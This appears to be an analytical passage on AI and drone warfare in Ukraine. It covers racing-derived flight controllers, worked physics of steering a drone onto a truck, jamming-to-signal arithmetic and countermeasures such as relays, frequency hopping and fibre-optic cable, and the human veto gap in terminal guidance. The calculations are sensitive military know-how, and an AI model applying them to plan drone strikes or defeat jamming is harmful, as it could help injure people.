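Suppose a drone is flying at 100 km/h straight towards a truck 100 metres away, and the truck is crossing its path at 36 km/h. The line between them rotates at about 0.1 radians per second. With N set to 3, the drone has to accelerate sideways at about 8 metres per second squared, which is less than gravity. SkyDreamer reached six times gravity, so steering onto the truck uses a small part of what a racing controller can do.

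This may explain why there is so little sign of racing software in weapons. No public account seems to describe a fielded strike drone whose flight controller learned by reinforcement learning, as MonoRace's did. There is no obvious need for such a controller when the target is a truck on an open road, and an image tracker and a simple steering rule are enough for modules such as NORDA's. Some software does use machine learning, but to recognise objects, as X-Drone's does for oil tanks. Manufacturers have good reasons to keep their methods secret, so a learned flight controller could be in service without outsiders knowing.

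Racing experience does transfer more directly when the target is a gate-like opening, such as the doorways that troubled Jajcay's pilots. Reaching that target through trees adds another problem. Sun and colleagues rewarded their drone for avoiding obstacles, but its depth camera registered gates as obstacles, so it learned to fly around them. They had to balance that reward against another for passing through the gates. Designers of a strike drone would have to settle the same conflict, because the drone would need to avoid every tree and then hit the truck.

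### The weight of a warhead

A racing drone carries only what it needs to race. The motors of the drone in *On Your Own* can produce about seven times the thrust it needs to hover, but a warhead would use up much of that surplus.

If T is the ratio of thrust to weight, a drone that holds its height can accelerate sideways at √(T² − 1) times gravity. Its tightest level turn at speed v then has a radius of

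r = v² / (g × √(T² − 1))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 100 km/h, ignoring air resistance, a drone with T = 7 can turn in about 11 metres. If it carries a load equal to its own weight, T falls to 3.5 and the radius grows to 23 metres. With twice its own weight on board it needs 37 metres, and a course that demands sharp turns at that speed is out of reach whoever or whatever is flying.

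Some military buyers want drones that can lift much more. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest for drones that can lift four times their own weight and came close to finding one, according to Terrill (2026). Such an aircraft would have little in common with a racing drone.

The training method carries over to a heavier drone better than the agility does. A load equal to the drone's weight halves the thrust available per kilogram. That is at or beyond the edge of the variation covered in MonoRace's training, so engineers would have to train a new controller with the heavier drone in the simulator. This isn't a serious obstacle, since the Zurich team's many-track controller took two hours to train on one graphics card.

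### Where agility would matter

Some military tasks require hard manoeuvring, most clearly catching another drone, and learned controllers might be useful for them. In the textbook analysis of proportional navigation with N = 3, a pursuer may need up to three times the sideways acceleration of a target that keeps turning. A surveillance drone circling slowly is easy to catch, but an FPV drone that dodges at three times gravity could require its pursuer to reach nine times gravity, more than SkyDreamer managed. Geles and colleagues did related work, training drones to race hard against moving opponents, but those drones got each other's positions from motion capture. An interceptor has to find its target with its own camera, against sky or trees.

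Evasion is less developed. A controller rewarded for progress flies the quickest line to its goal, which makes it predictable to someone with a shotgun. Engineers could also reward it for swerving, but they would need a realistic simulation of the shooter, and none of the racing studies includes one.

Inside buildings, turning tightly matters more than top speed. Using only its own sensors, SkyDreamer flew loops at 13 metres per second in an area six metres square, but the layout was known and there was no furniture, doors or people. That control, combined with obstacle avoidance that works without motion capture, would be useful to assault teams as well as rescue teams. Verraest and colleagues list obstacle avoidance, unseen tracks and unstructured environments as future work.

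### Computers, factories and job offers

The hardware carries over with little change. SkyDreamer runs on an Nvidia Jetson Orin NX, a computer small enough for a drone weighing less than a kilogram, and takes just over four milliseconds to process an image and choose motor commands. Sun and colleagues ran their controller on a Raspberry Pi, a computer popular with hobbyists. The wreckage at the Zaporizhzhia petrol station also contained a small Nvidia computer, and racing teams have shown that such computers can control fast flight.

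The AI Grand Prix has an industrial link to the military through Neros, which makes the drone that every team flies. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from Neros and the other successful companies in its competition for cheap drones. Anduril founded the race, but its own drones are too large for the course, according to DroneXL (2026), so it isn't testing them there.

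Anduril gets recruits from the race, and publicity for its approach to drones. When someone suggested sponsoring an ordinary race with human pilots, its founder, Palmer Luckey, called that "a really dumb thing for Anduril to sponsor". Luckey said the company's whole pitch was that "you don't have to have a person micromanaging each drone". The prizes are a share of $500,000 and a job at the company. Recruiters also planned to screen the best university entrants at the semi-final for internships and junior posts. Semafor reported that a winner from China could not have the job because of national security concerns, which suggests that Anduril does not see the race purely as sport.

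Of the three possible transfers, the transfer of engineering experience has the best evidence, and it doesn't depend on whether any racing program works outdoors. Someone who has spent a year getting a camera, a cheap computer and four motors to work together can apply what they learned, about debugging as much as about algorithms, to a terminal guidance module.

Universities also sometimes serve both racing and the military. At Purdue, students race autonomous model aeroplanes in a hall fitted with motion-capture cameras. Defence partners use the same cameras to check the control software of future military drones, according to Purdue University's *Purdue twins win racing competition for fixed-wing drones*.

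### The researchers' aims and the AlphaGo comparison

Racing researchers tend to describe civilian uses. *Learning Agile, Vision-based Drone Flight* (2023), from the Zurich laboratory, names disaster response and structural inspection. *On Your Own* mentions defence only in a list of industries that use drones, alongside agriculture and logistics. Green and colleagues warn that safety-critical uses would need backup controllers and more reliable vision, but they do not discuss weapons.

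An arms company can use much of this work whatever the researchers intended, because it is open. Sun's team has published its code, and the TII team has released recordings of a world champion's flights.

Bunker and Bunker went much further than the researchers when they made the comparison to AlphaGo. DeGeurin makes the comparison more carefully. Most famous AI victories over humans, from chess to video games, took place in simulated or structured settings that favoured the machine, whereas the Delft drone won on a physical track meant for human pilots.

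The comparison with AlphaGo is apt, but it counts against the military conclusion that Bunker and Bunker draw from it, because the race track was highly structured too. A Go board is identical in every match, so AlphaGo could practise the exact game it would play. A controller trained on a copy of the race hall has nearly the same advantage, but would lose it over a battlefield where the enemy moves and hides the targets. The SkyDreamer paper, written by some of MonoRace's own builders, says that champion-level systems "cannot generalize beyond the highly structured settings they were designed for". Davide Scaramuzza said much the same of Swift.

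The objection is weaker than it was a year ago. In 2025 the best method for flying new tracks scored 2.4 percent on the Zurich team's test, and in 2026 the team's own method scored 69.8 percent. If vision improves at a similar rate, drones may soon fly fast through unmapped places. A person or other software would still have to choose their targets.

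## How jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone, and what keeps it open

The third premise is that jamming breaks the link at the moment of attack, and the fourth is that armies have no adequate way to keep the link open. Both depend on where the receivers are, because a jammer's noise disrupts a signal only at its receiver. The control signal's receiver is on the drone and the video signal's is next to the pilot, so to jam both signals, an army has to get noise to two places that may be 10 kilometres apart.

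The control signal is the easier of the two to jam near a target. As the drone approaches a truck protected by a jammer, it also gets farther from its pilot, so the jammer's noise grows stronger while the control signal weakens.

### The ratio of jamming to signal

In open space a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it has travelled. The ratio of jamming to signal at the drone is therefore

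jamming ÷ signal = (jammer's power ÷ pilot's power) × (pilot's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

with both distances measured to the drone. Suppose the pilot has a 1-watt transmitter 10 kilometres away, and a 10-watt jammer is 200 metres away. The jammer has 10 times the power and is 50 times closer, so the ratio is 10 × 50², or 25,000 to 1. Engineers usually give such ratios in decibels (dB), which are ten times the base-10 logarithm, and this one comes to 44 dB.

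The formula assumes that both transmitters have equally good antennas and a clear view of the drone. It also assumes equal bandwidth, meaning that all of the jammer's noise falls on the frequencies the drone receives on. This last assumption favors the jammer. If its crew doesn't know which channel the pilot is using and has to cover 100 of them, only a hundredth of the noise lands on the right one. The ratio is then 250 to 1, which is still too high for an ordinary receiver to pick out the pilot's signal.

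By the same arithmetic, the link tends to fail late in the flight. Halfway to the target, the signal is ten times as strong as the noise from this 100-channel jammer. The two become equal about 2.5 kilometres from the jammer, and closer in, the noise quickly overwhelms the signal. Some receivers tolerate more noise than others, so this distance is only a rough guide to where the link fails.

Jammers, which armies once kept for their most valuable equipment, had also become common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles by late 2024, according to *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a Reuters report in The Christian Science Monitor. The jammer is therefore often at the target or moving with it.

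Jamming is limited partly because it also grounds the jammer's own side. Jajcay writes that Ukrainian jammers sometimes kept his team from taking off for several hours, and that Russian crews had the same problem with their own jammers. Ukrainian infantry with portable jammers would switch them on whenever they heard a drone, without waiting to find out whose it was.

### Hills and the video signal

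Distance favours the jammer less when it attacks the video. If the drone's 1-watt video transmitter and the 10-watt jammer are both about 10 kilometres from the pilot, the jamming is only 10 times as strong as the video signal at the pilot's receiver. A jammer on a truck also rarely has a clear line of sight to the pilot's antenna. To black out the picture reliably, an army needs a jammer that is more powerful, higher up or closer to the pilot. But video needs a wider channel than the control signal, because a moving picture contains far more information than stick movements.

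The enemy could also watch the video sent over older links. One of Molloy's interviewees described tuning a portable receiver to a drone's frequency to see where it was heading. Digital video that changes frequency according to a hidden pattern makes this much harder.

Terrain can cut off the pilot's picture even without jamming. Suppose the pilot's antenna is 5 metres above flat ground, the target is 10 kilometres away, and a hill 60 metres high stands 500 metres in front of the target. A straight line from the antenna over the hilltop passes about 63 metres above the target, so a drone diving at the target loses its direct link below that height. In a 45-degree dive at 100 km/h, that is roughly the last three seconds of flight. Radio waves bend around obstacles to some extent, lower frequencies more than higher ones, so the signal may weaken rather than vanish.

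A pilot can keep the drone high for longer to maintain the link, but this also puts it in the line of sight of more jammers. When the video cuts out during a dive, the crew can't always tell whether the signal was jammed or blocked by a hill.

### Jamming and faking satellite navigation

Satellite navigation is much easier to jam than a pilot's control signal, because GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up and their signals are extremely faint when they arrive. The signal from a 1-watt jammer 10 kilometres away, with a clear view of the drone, is more than 10,000 times as strong when it reaches the drone.

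An army can also fake the satellite signals, which is called spoofing. A transmitter sends imitations that are slightly stronger than the real signals and have altered timing. The receiver uses the timing to work out where it is, so it calculates the wrong position. A jammed receiver usually reports that it has no position, but a spoofed one may report a false position without warning.

Neither method has much effect on a piloted FPV drone in its final dive. The Ukrainian models that Jajcay flew had no GPS receiver, and he notes that jamming would often have made one useless. If GPS were dependable, a drone that had lost contact with its pilot could fly on to the stored coordinates of a building. Satellite jamming removes that simple fallback, so the drone needs another way to find its position or its target, and the obvious candidate is software that uses the camera.

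### How many drones get through

In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that the strike rate of most FPV units had fallen to between 30 and 50 percent, and could be as low as 10 percent for new pilots. The official said jamming was the main problem. The Reuters report does not explain where the figures came from, and they are now more than two years old.

Robert Brovdi, then a regiment commander and later the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, gave a lower success rate of 20 to 40 percent for both armies, according to Ukrinform's *Efficiency of FPV drone use by AFU, Russian forces*. His regiment kept its own records and counted a flight as a success only if the drone struck its target and someone recorded the impact. It is unclear how he knew the Russian rate. He also blamed faulty electronics, early detonations and gunfire, so jamming accounts for only part of the failures.

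Jajcay's count from 2024 and 2025 is more useful because it separates the causes of loss. His team lost 31 percent of its sorties to enemy jamming, about 3 percent to jamming by its own side, and at least another 3 percent to interference from other drones. The team hit the intended target on 43 percent of its sorties. If the sorties lost to enemy jamming had succeeded as often as the rest, the figure would have been about 62 percent.

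That calculation probably understates the harm, because it leaves out missions that never took off. When Jajcay included requests the team had to turn down because of weather, technical faults or interference, the success rate fell to between 20 and 30 percent. But his commanders sometimes insisted on flying when enemy jammers were almost certainly running, which increased drone losses.

In May 2025, the commander of a drone battalion in Ukraine's Azov brigade, call sign Yas, estimated that a radio-controlled drone's chance of reaching its target could drop to 30 percent, partly because of crowded frequencies. Yas put the chance for a drone on a fibre-optic cable at 50 percent or more (Altman, 2025, *Inside Ukraine’s Fiber-Optic Drone War*). These figures are one commander's impressions, and a drone that reaches its target may still miss it.

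Ukrinform's *Три хвилини на ціль* (2026) gives a more recent but different measure, reporting that hits by the drones of Ukraine's National Guard became twice as frequent in 2026. This could mean that more drones get through or that the Guard flies more of them. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) says that terminal guidance has largely solved the problem Jajcay described.

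The evidence for the third premise is good for radio-controlled drones near a working jammer. Jajcay calls FPV operations "effectively impossible" once the jammers were on. The evidence on timing is weaker, because none of these counts includes each drone's distance from the target when it lost its link. Support for the claim that links fail during the final approach comes mainly from the physics and pilots' accounts.

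### Frequencies, antennas and relays

The cheapest remedy is to use a frequency that the jammer does not cover. In 2023 most FPV drones used two bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. Molloy found that by 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and neither army had enough jammers to cover the whole range along the front. Changing frequency requires a different radio and antenna but adds little weight. However, simple antennas get longer as the frequency falls, and one for 300 megahertz is about 25 centimetres long, about the width of many FPV drones.

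The advantage is also temporary. Yas said that whenever his unit moved to a new channel, Russian forces learned to jam it and quickly shared the method with their other units. Friendly drones crowd the usable channels too. In Jajcay's sector, as many as a dozen teams used the same handful of frequencies, and one team might wait half an hour for its turn to take off.

With frequency hopping, the transmitter and receiver jump between channels many times a second in an order both have stored. The jammer must guess the order or spread its power over every channel. Jajcay described hopping as still rare on FPV drones in mid-2025.

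Crews can also strengthen the pilot's signal at the drone. A directional antenna does this by concentrating the power in one direction, but the crew has to keep it pointed at the drone, and hills still block the signal. One of Molloy's interviewees said that better antennas and signal boosters extended the reach of a Mavic, a common Chinese camera drone, from 3 kilometres to 15, though 15 was possible only with luck and no jamming. In open space, five times the range requires a signal 25 times as strong.

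A relay drone receives the pilot's signal and retransmits it from much closer to the drone being flown. It can also pass the signal over a hill that blocks the direct path. Yas's crews would land a relay on the roof of a building before flying a second drone inside, and he called the resulting picture "just perfect". But the crew then needs an extra aircraft, which can run out of battery and which the enemy can shoot at.

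The table applies these remedies to the earlier example, in which the jammer is 200 metres from the drone.

| Change to the example | Jamming ÷ signal at the drone |
|---|---|
| None | 25,000 (44 dB) |
| Signal 25 times stronger | 1,000 (30 dB) |
| 1-watt relay placed 1 km from the drone | 250 (24 dB) |
| Jammer has to cover 100 channels | 250 (24 dB) |
| Relay, and jammer has to cover 100 channels | 2.5 (4 dB) |
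| All three | 0.1 (−10 dB) |

No single remedy comes close to beating a jammer at this distance, but a combination might. The last row is optimistic, since the relay would have to carry the better antenna and the booster. The relay also has to pick up the pilot's signal. If it hovers 1.2 kilometres from the jammer and 9 kilometres from the pilot, the jamming it receives will be more than 500 times as strong as that signal on any channel the jammer concentrates on. It therefore needs an antenna that points back towards the pilot, or a separate frequency that the enemy has not found.

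An army can also destroy the jammer instead of trying to overpower its signal. One of Molloy's interviewees said that his unit often sent one drone to find and destroy the jamming station before sending the rest. Investigators at the Centre for Information Resilience counted nearly 80 Ukrainian attacks on Russian air-defence and electronic-warfare equipment in March and April 2026, a 300 percent increase, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia*.

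### Satellite links

A drone with a Starlink terminal connects to its pilot through satellites, so the pilot can be almost any distance away and hills near the target don't block the signal. Rob Lee, a specialist on the Russian military, told the Kyiv Independent that Starlink was "almost impossible to jam". This is mainly because the terminal sends and receives in a narrow beam aimed at the sky, and a jammer on the ground is off to one side of that beam.

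Even Starlink's smallest standard terminal weighs about a kilogram, which is a drawback for small drones. The terminal is also lost in the attack. But Roy Gardiner, an analyst who tracks the war from open sources, told 404 Media in 2026 that the terminal had become cheaper than the longest spools of fibre-optic cable.

The bigger weakness is that an outside company owns the satellites. Russian forces also used Starlink until they lost nearly all access to it, a loss Lee called game-changing, and they have no comparable system. Ukraine depends on the same company, and Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reported in October that disruptions to the service threatened Ukraine's progress in intercepting jet-powered drones.

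Russia may also have found a way to interfere with the signal. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Командир РФ Варяг рассказал о дронах ВСУ "Баба-яга" на оптоволокне* (2026) reports a war correspondent's claim that a new device cuts Ukrainian drones off from Starlink, and that each device covers about 20 square kilometres (a radius of 2.5 kilometres). The Russian government owns the newspaper, and nobody seems to have confirmed the claim.

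### Fibre-optic cable

Fibre-optic cable is the strongest evidence that jamming doesn't force armies to use autonomous drones. The drone carries a spool of glass fibre about as thick as a hair, which unwinds as it flies, so it doesn't have to drag the fibre along. Pulses of light carry commands to the drone and video back to the pilot. There is no radio receiver to jam, and hills and basement walls don't interrupt the video as long as the fibre is intact.

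The pilot can therefore watch the target until impact. With a working fibre, the crew at Borysivka could have turned their drone away in the last second.

Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert, documented the first Russian fibre-optic drones on 7 March 2024, and Molloy writes that Ukraine copied them within a week. One interviewee's company in Ukraine had already built such a drone in 2022, but had to pay $1,000 for 500 metres of cable.

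The range has grown quickly since then. It was typically 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, and some crews have since reached 40 or 50. Russia has reportedly reached 65. Safronov (2026), in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*, reports that a Chinese company offers 100-kilometre reels on the Russian market. That doesn't mean a small drone can carry one into combat and unwind it without the fibre breaking.

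A fibre-optic drone has no radio transmitter to power, so it can also land beside a road, wait for hours with its camera on, and take off when a vehicle appears. Crews fly these drones down corridors and staircases into shelters where a radio drone would lose its signal at once.

Ukrainian units have adopted fibre unevenly. In May 2025 it accounted for less than 5 percent of the drones in Yas's battalion. *Drone shortages and severed links* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2026) reports a Ukrainian military analyst's January 2026 estimate of no more than 15 percent along the whole front. By September the share in the National Guard had risen from about a fifth to 70 percent, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). These figures cover different forces and don't form a single trend, but the National Guard's shift shows that a large organisation can respond to jamming by putting most of its drones on fibre.

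### The limits of fibre

Considerable evidence supports the usual objection that cable cannot replace radio everywhere. A spool weighs more than a kilogram, according to Ukrainska Pravda, while the explosive on the drones Jajcay describes weighed at most 1.5 kilograms. The extra weight limits the warhead or battery a drone can carry and shifts its centre of gravity. In the woods of Russia's Kursk region, drones had to slow down to keep their cables off the trees, and Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns. Around Pokrovsk, so much discarded fibre covered the ground that it wrapped around vehicles' wheels and axles and stopped them.

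Fibre drones also fail because of manufacturing defects. A kink or uneven winding ruins a spool. Ukrainian manufacturers mostly use homemade winding machines, and a momentary power cut can spoil a whole batch. One crew commander told Ukrainska Pravda that a vehicle had made three or four runs under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective. Yas's estimate of a 50 percent success rate applied only to drones that worked properly at launch.

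In 2025 a fibre drone with a range of 10 kilometres cost about $1,200, by Yas's estimate, and Jajcay put the materials for a radio sortie at about $500. If half the fibre drones reach their targets, each arrival costs $2,400, so radio drones are cheaper per arrival unless fewer than about one in five gets through. By this rough calculation, fibre is worth its price near active jammers or inside buildings, but an army that counts only materials has little reason to use it for every attack.

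Fibre has since become much more expensive. The Kyiv Independent reported that the price of a 50-kilometre spool had risen from about $300 to $2,500, when a simple radio drone could cost as little as $350. *Стало известно, что осложнит выпуск дронов на Украине* (Nikolaev, 2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of a Financial Times report, gives a rise from about $4 to $30 a kilometre since the spring. A Ukrainian drone company cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger fiber optic cable shortage, squeezing Ukrainian drone operations* reported a tenfold increase. The price levels don't match exactly, but all three sources put the increase at between seven and ten times. The increase affects long-range drones most, since at $30 a kilometre the fibre costs $300 for a 10-kilometre flight and $1,500 for a 50-kilometre one.

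Part of the cause is the construction of AI data centres, which use the same kind of fibre. Ukraine makes none of its own, and Ukrainian drones destroyed Russia's only fibre factory in 2025, so both countries buy from China. The American Ceramic Society reports that major Chinese manufacturers have orders booked into early 2027, and that a new plant to make the glass rods they draw into fibre takes 18 to 24 months to build. Ukraine is at a particular disadvantage because its purchases are split between hundreds of companies and middlemen, according to the Financial Times report that Nikolaev summarises.

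The cable also keeps the pilot within its own length of the target, and Forces News, citing the London research institute RUSI, reports that Russia's Rubicon units hunt Ukrainian drone operators. This danger is a weaker objection than supply, because a fibre drone emits no radio signal that could reveal its pilot's position, and longer spools let pilots work from farther back. The stronger objection is that every fibre drone needs a skilled pilot for the whole flight. Several operators told Jajcay that they resisted using fibre drones. A Ukrainian drone specialist told the Kyiv Independent that over four months Russia had recruited only 16 percent of the students it wanted as drone operators.

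The fourth premise is false as a claim about physics, because radio jamming cannot affect a fibre link and satellite links are very hard to jam. It is partly true in practice, because neither army can count on enough fibre, satellite access or pilots for every attack. Even when fibre is scarce, software is not the only option, since a few fibre drones can destroy the jammers so that cheaper radio drones can follow. But software that costs less than a long spool of fibre will be attractive even where a cable would work, and Gardiner expects the fibre shortage to speed up the move to partly autonomous drones.

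## Terminal guidance: the machine completes an attack that a human began

Terminal guidance software steers a drone onto a target its pilot has already marked. It needs no radio link, so jamming can stop the attack only by cutting the pilot's link before the drone locks onto the target. Ukrainian soldiers call the technique last-mile navigation, according to CSIS, although the distance is usually shorter. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, put it at 100 to 1,000 metres in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*.

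### Homing missiles, autopilots and target selection

The term "terminal guidance" is older than the drones and appears in the title of a 1997 report by AGARD, a NATO advisory group, *Precision Terminal Guidance for Munitions*. The Javelin, an American anti-tank missile from the same decade, divided the work between human and machine much as a Ukrainian strike drone does now. The gunner locks the missile onto the heat image of a tank and fires. The missile then steers itself, and the gunner can't call it back.

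Armies have let machines complete attacks for decades, but with much more expensive weapons. A Javelin missile costs well over $100,000, while a guidance module for an FPV drone costs $100 or less, so an army can afford to use a drone with one against a single truck or motorcycle. The FPV pilot also marks the target in worse conditions, in flight and on a small picture that jamming may already be degrading, whereas a Javelin gunner normally marks it before launch through the launcher's sight.

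According to the Institute for the Study of War, both armies have been working since at least mid-2023 on drones that can interpret camera images. Breaking Defense reports that the technique still didn't work on small, cheap drones in early 2024, and that Russia seemed to have given up on it for the Lancet, a larger strike drone. Axe dates its large-scale use to 2025 on Ukrainian FPV drones and to 2026 on longer-range winged drones.

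An autopilot is simpler than terminal guidance because it needs no target. It holds a height and direction, or follows a stored route, regardless of what is on the ground. News reports often do not distinguish between the two. In September 2026 the Russian state agency Tass quoted a security source who said that Ukraine was using autonomously guided drones against Russia and that most flew pre-programmed routes (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). A drone needs only an autopilot to follow a route, and it is unclear from the source's description how the drones found their targets at the end.

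Terminal guidance also leaves target selection to the pilot, at least by design. The software must track the object the pilot marked, and in principle it can do so without knowing whether that object is a tank or a tractor. Some newer products also search for targets, which requires software that can recognise them.

### From target lock to impact

Euromaidan Press describes video that Russian forces intercepted from a Ukrainian FPV drone during an attack. Early in the footage the drone loses its signal several times. After 56 seconds a menu appears with a message that the system is waiting for the pilot to confirm a target. Six seconds later the drone has locked on, and "Aim" on the pilot's display has changed to "Attacking". The drone then flies to the marked point without further input.

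The pilot may have been watching the target for some time before the menu appeared, but the confirmation itself took six seconds at most.

Drone manufacturers told CSIS that the VGI-9 was among the most widely used systems of this kind. Its pilot flies to the area and searches for a target using an enlarged view in the corner of the screen. The display also warns of jamming. If the signal is failing, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode, an autopilot that holds height, speed and direction. If the drone comes out on the far side of the jammed area, the pilot can look for a target there.

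Once the pilot has locked onto a target, the software tracks it in the picture and flies the drone towards it. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law uses a separate algorithm for each task. It also uses a neural network to keep redrawing the target's outline, because a moving truck changes shape in the picture as it turns and gets bigger as the drone approaches.

A pilot who still has a working link can intervene. With the VGI-9, the pilot can make small corrections, for instance towards the thinner armour on a tank, and NORDA's test pilot broke off two dives.

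| Stage | What the pilot does | What the software does | If the link drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight to the area | Flies and navigates | Can hold height, speed and direction | The drone may coast through the jamming or crash |
| Search | Looks for a target in the video | Enlarges part of the picture | No attack, unless the link comes back |
| Target lock | Marks an object and approves the attack | Starts to follow the object | The attack fails if the link drops before the lock |
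| Approach | Can correct the aim or break off | Follows the object and steers | The attack continues and nobody can stop it |

How long nobody can stop it depends on the distance and the speed. At 100 km/h a drone covers 27.8 metres a second, so from a lock at 500 metres the approach takes

500 ÷ 27.8 = 18 seconds.

If the link drops immediately after the lock, no human can veto the attack during those 18 seconds. A person can walk about 25 metres in that time, far enough to come out of a house and reach a truck parked in the road.

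A lock at that distance and speed leaves at most 18 seconds without a veto, and many gaps will be shorter. CSIS puts the radius of the portable jammers that protect valuable Russian equipment at roughly 200 to 300 metres. If the link fails only when the drone enters that radius, the pilot has no veto for the last 7 to 11 seconds. Even a working link may not allow a veto right up to impact, because CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds. With a delay that long, a command to turn away sent during the last 55 to 85 metres would arrive too late.

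An unguided drone that loses its link can't be recalled either. Jajcay's pilots gave up their veto when they climbed and let inertia carry the drone down. But their drones often missed, whereas a guided drone is likely to reach the target even if the attack has become a mistake. Whether a human still controls such an attack is a legal and moral question that depends on more than the number of seconds involved.

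### Modules, interceptors and the Hornet

The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres. It costs less than $100, and around 20 brigades use it, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. CSIS puts the price at $50 to $100. The drone maker Vyriy has begun mass-producing an FPV model with the module fitted, according to United24 Media's *New AI-Guided Drone System Helps Ukraine Bypass Russian Jamming*.

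By November 2025 Ukraine had introduced dozens of systems like the TFL-1, and some were in thousands of drones, Hunder writes. NORDA alone had supplied more than 50,000 modules to frontline units by the end of that year, according to The New York Times.

Terminal guidance has also spread to interceptors, drones that ram or blow up other drones in the air. Censor.NET's *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works* (2026) reports that one of them, the LITAVR, can lock onto a target up to 2 kilometres away, depending on the weather. The operator confirms the target by eye and presses an "Intercept" button. The interceptor then steers itself, though the operator still controls the thrust and can set off the explosive. The manufacturer, F-Drones, has fitted the system to every LITAVR since March 2026 without raising the price of 83,000 hryvnias (a little under $2,000).

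At 2 kilometres, the time between lock and impact depends mainly on which way the target is flying. The LITAVR has a top speed of 300 km/h, and its targets include Shaheds, the long-range strike drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. If a Shahed flies at 180 km/h, the interceptor reaches it in 15 seconds head-on but needs a minute to catch it from behind. A minute without a human veto matters less here because nobody is aboard the target, though falling wreckage from both drones could still hurt people on the ground.

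Ukraine's Defence Ministry is also buying 8,000 Octopus interceptors with automatic terminal guidance, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine approves more than two new drone systems a day this year* (2026).

The largest reported use of AI guidance in combat involves the Hornet, a winged drone that can circle an area before it dives. Perennial Autonomy, which Eric Schmidt founded, makes both the Hornet and the Bumblebee. A defence source told the military publisher Janes on 2 September 2026 that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in the previous three months, or about 110 a day. The source said that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting, and that the drone's range exceeded 200 kilometres. Hills or the curve of the Earth would block a direct radio link well short of that distance.

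These figures come from one unnamed source. They are plausible in terms of production, because a sales pamphlet from early 2025, obtained by The New York Times, promised a future output of more than 6,000 Hornets a month. The phrase "guidance and targeting" is harder to interpret because, according to a Janes reference work cited by Rozouvan, the Hornet's optical system can detect targets autonomously as well as track and attack them. The count of 10,000 may therefore include both attacks in which a person marked the target and attacks in which software found it first.

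### How many of Ukraine's drones have it

In 2024 Ukraine contracted for nearly 2 million drones, and Bondar could identify only 10,000 with AI guidance, or 0.5 percent, though she cautioned that the true number might be much higher. She also estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on half of all new drones in 2025, according to Breaking Defense. Writers often cite this estimate as a Ukrainian plan, but Ukraine never published such a target.

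Ukraine almost certainly didn't fit terminal guidance to half of its FPV drones. Its armed forces were due to receive 3 million FPV drones by the end of 2025 (Hubina, 2025, *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*), so half would have been 1.5 million. The two largest deliveries on public record are NORDA's 50,000 modules and the 30,000 AI-enhanced weapons that X-Drone says it supplied, which together equal less than 3 percent of the 3 million. This count omits The Fourth Law and dozens of other makers, and it includes some long-range X-Drone weapons that aren't FPV drones. But to reach half, the other makers would have had to supply about 1.4 million units. At the end of 2025, The New York Times still described drones under full human control as far more abundant than the rest.

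No comparable total seems to exist for 2026. The Hornet figures and F-Drones' decision to fit guidance as standard suggest that the share has grown a good deal, at least among longer-range drones and interceptors. Among short-range drones, fibre-optic cable is a strong alternative to terminal guidance. According to Vivdych, it now controls 70 percent of the drones the National Guard uses.

### The claim of a three- to fourfold rise in hits

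The best-known figure for the benefit of terminal guidance comes from CSIS, which reports that it raises the success rate of attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent and calls this a three- to fourfold improvement. The numbers come from Bondar's interviews with Ukrainian officers and drone companies, several of whom agreed on them, and not from a trial.

CSIS adds that one or two guided drones can do work that used to take eight or nine, but this only restates its estimate of hit rates. An army needs about eight drones for each hit at a hit rate of 12 percent, and about 1.3 at 75 percent. Other outlets have repeated the claim widely but add little evidence for it. Breaking Defense took its figures from CSIS. Forces News' *Ukraine is winning the AI drone race* reports that guidance can make "even the most rookie pilot four times as effective", but doesn't identify the data.

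The size of the improvement depends heavily on the pilot's skill. A rise in the hit rate from 20 percent to between 70 and 80 percent is about fourfold, while a rise from 10 percent would be seven- or eightfold. But highly skilled pilots told Bondar that they hit 30 to 50 percent of the time without guidance, so for them a rate of 70 to 80 percent would be 1.4 to 2.7 times as high.

A team that already hits more than a third of the time cannot triple its hit rate. Overcoming enemy jamming completely would probably have raised the hit rate of Jajcay's team from 43 percent to about 62 percent, an increase of less than half.

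CSIS also doesn't explain what the 70 to 80 percent is a percentage of. Suppose six in ten drones survive long enough for the pilot to lock onto a target, and three-quarters of those hit it. The success rate is 75 percent for drones that locked on but only 45 percent for all drones launched. If the interviewees counted only locked drones for the software's success rate but all launched drones for the rate without it, they made the software look much better than it is.

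A count of hits also includes strikes that fail to stop the target. According to CSIS, operators expect a guided drone to land within a "reasonable impact radius", so it will probably strike the tank but perhaps not where the armour is thin. Forces News, by contrast, writes that such drones strike "in exactly the right spot". In April 2025 a guided Bumblebee hit a Russian armoured vehicle covered in anti-drone protection, but the vehicle kept going until a second Bumblebee hit and immobilised it.

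Only the TFL-1 has test results with a stated number of attacks. The module hit its target in all 10 trial launches. Ukraine's Nemesis brigade then bought 100 modules and reported a success rate of about 50 percent in the first 20 combat uses, according to UAS Vision. With so few attacks, the long-run success rate in combat could be anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent, a range that includes what a skilled pilot manages unaided. The drop from trial to combat is unsurprising, but it is a good reason to distrust success rates from test ranges.

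| Reported success rate | Number of attacks | Comparison | Where the figure comes from |
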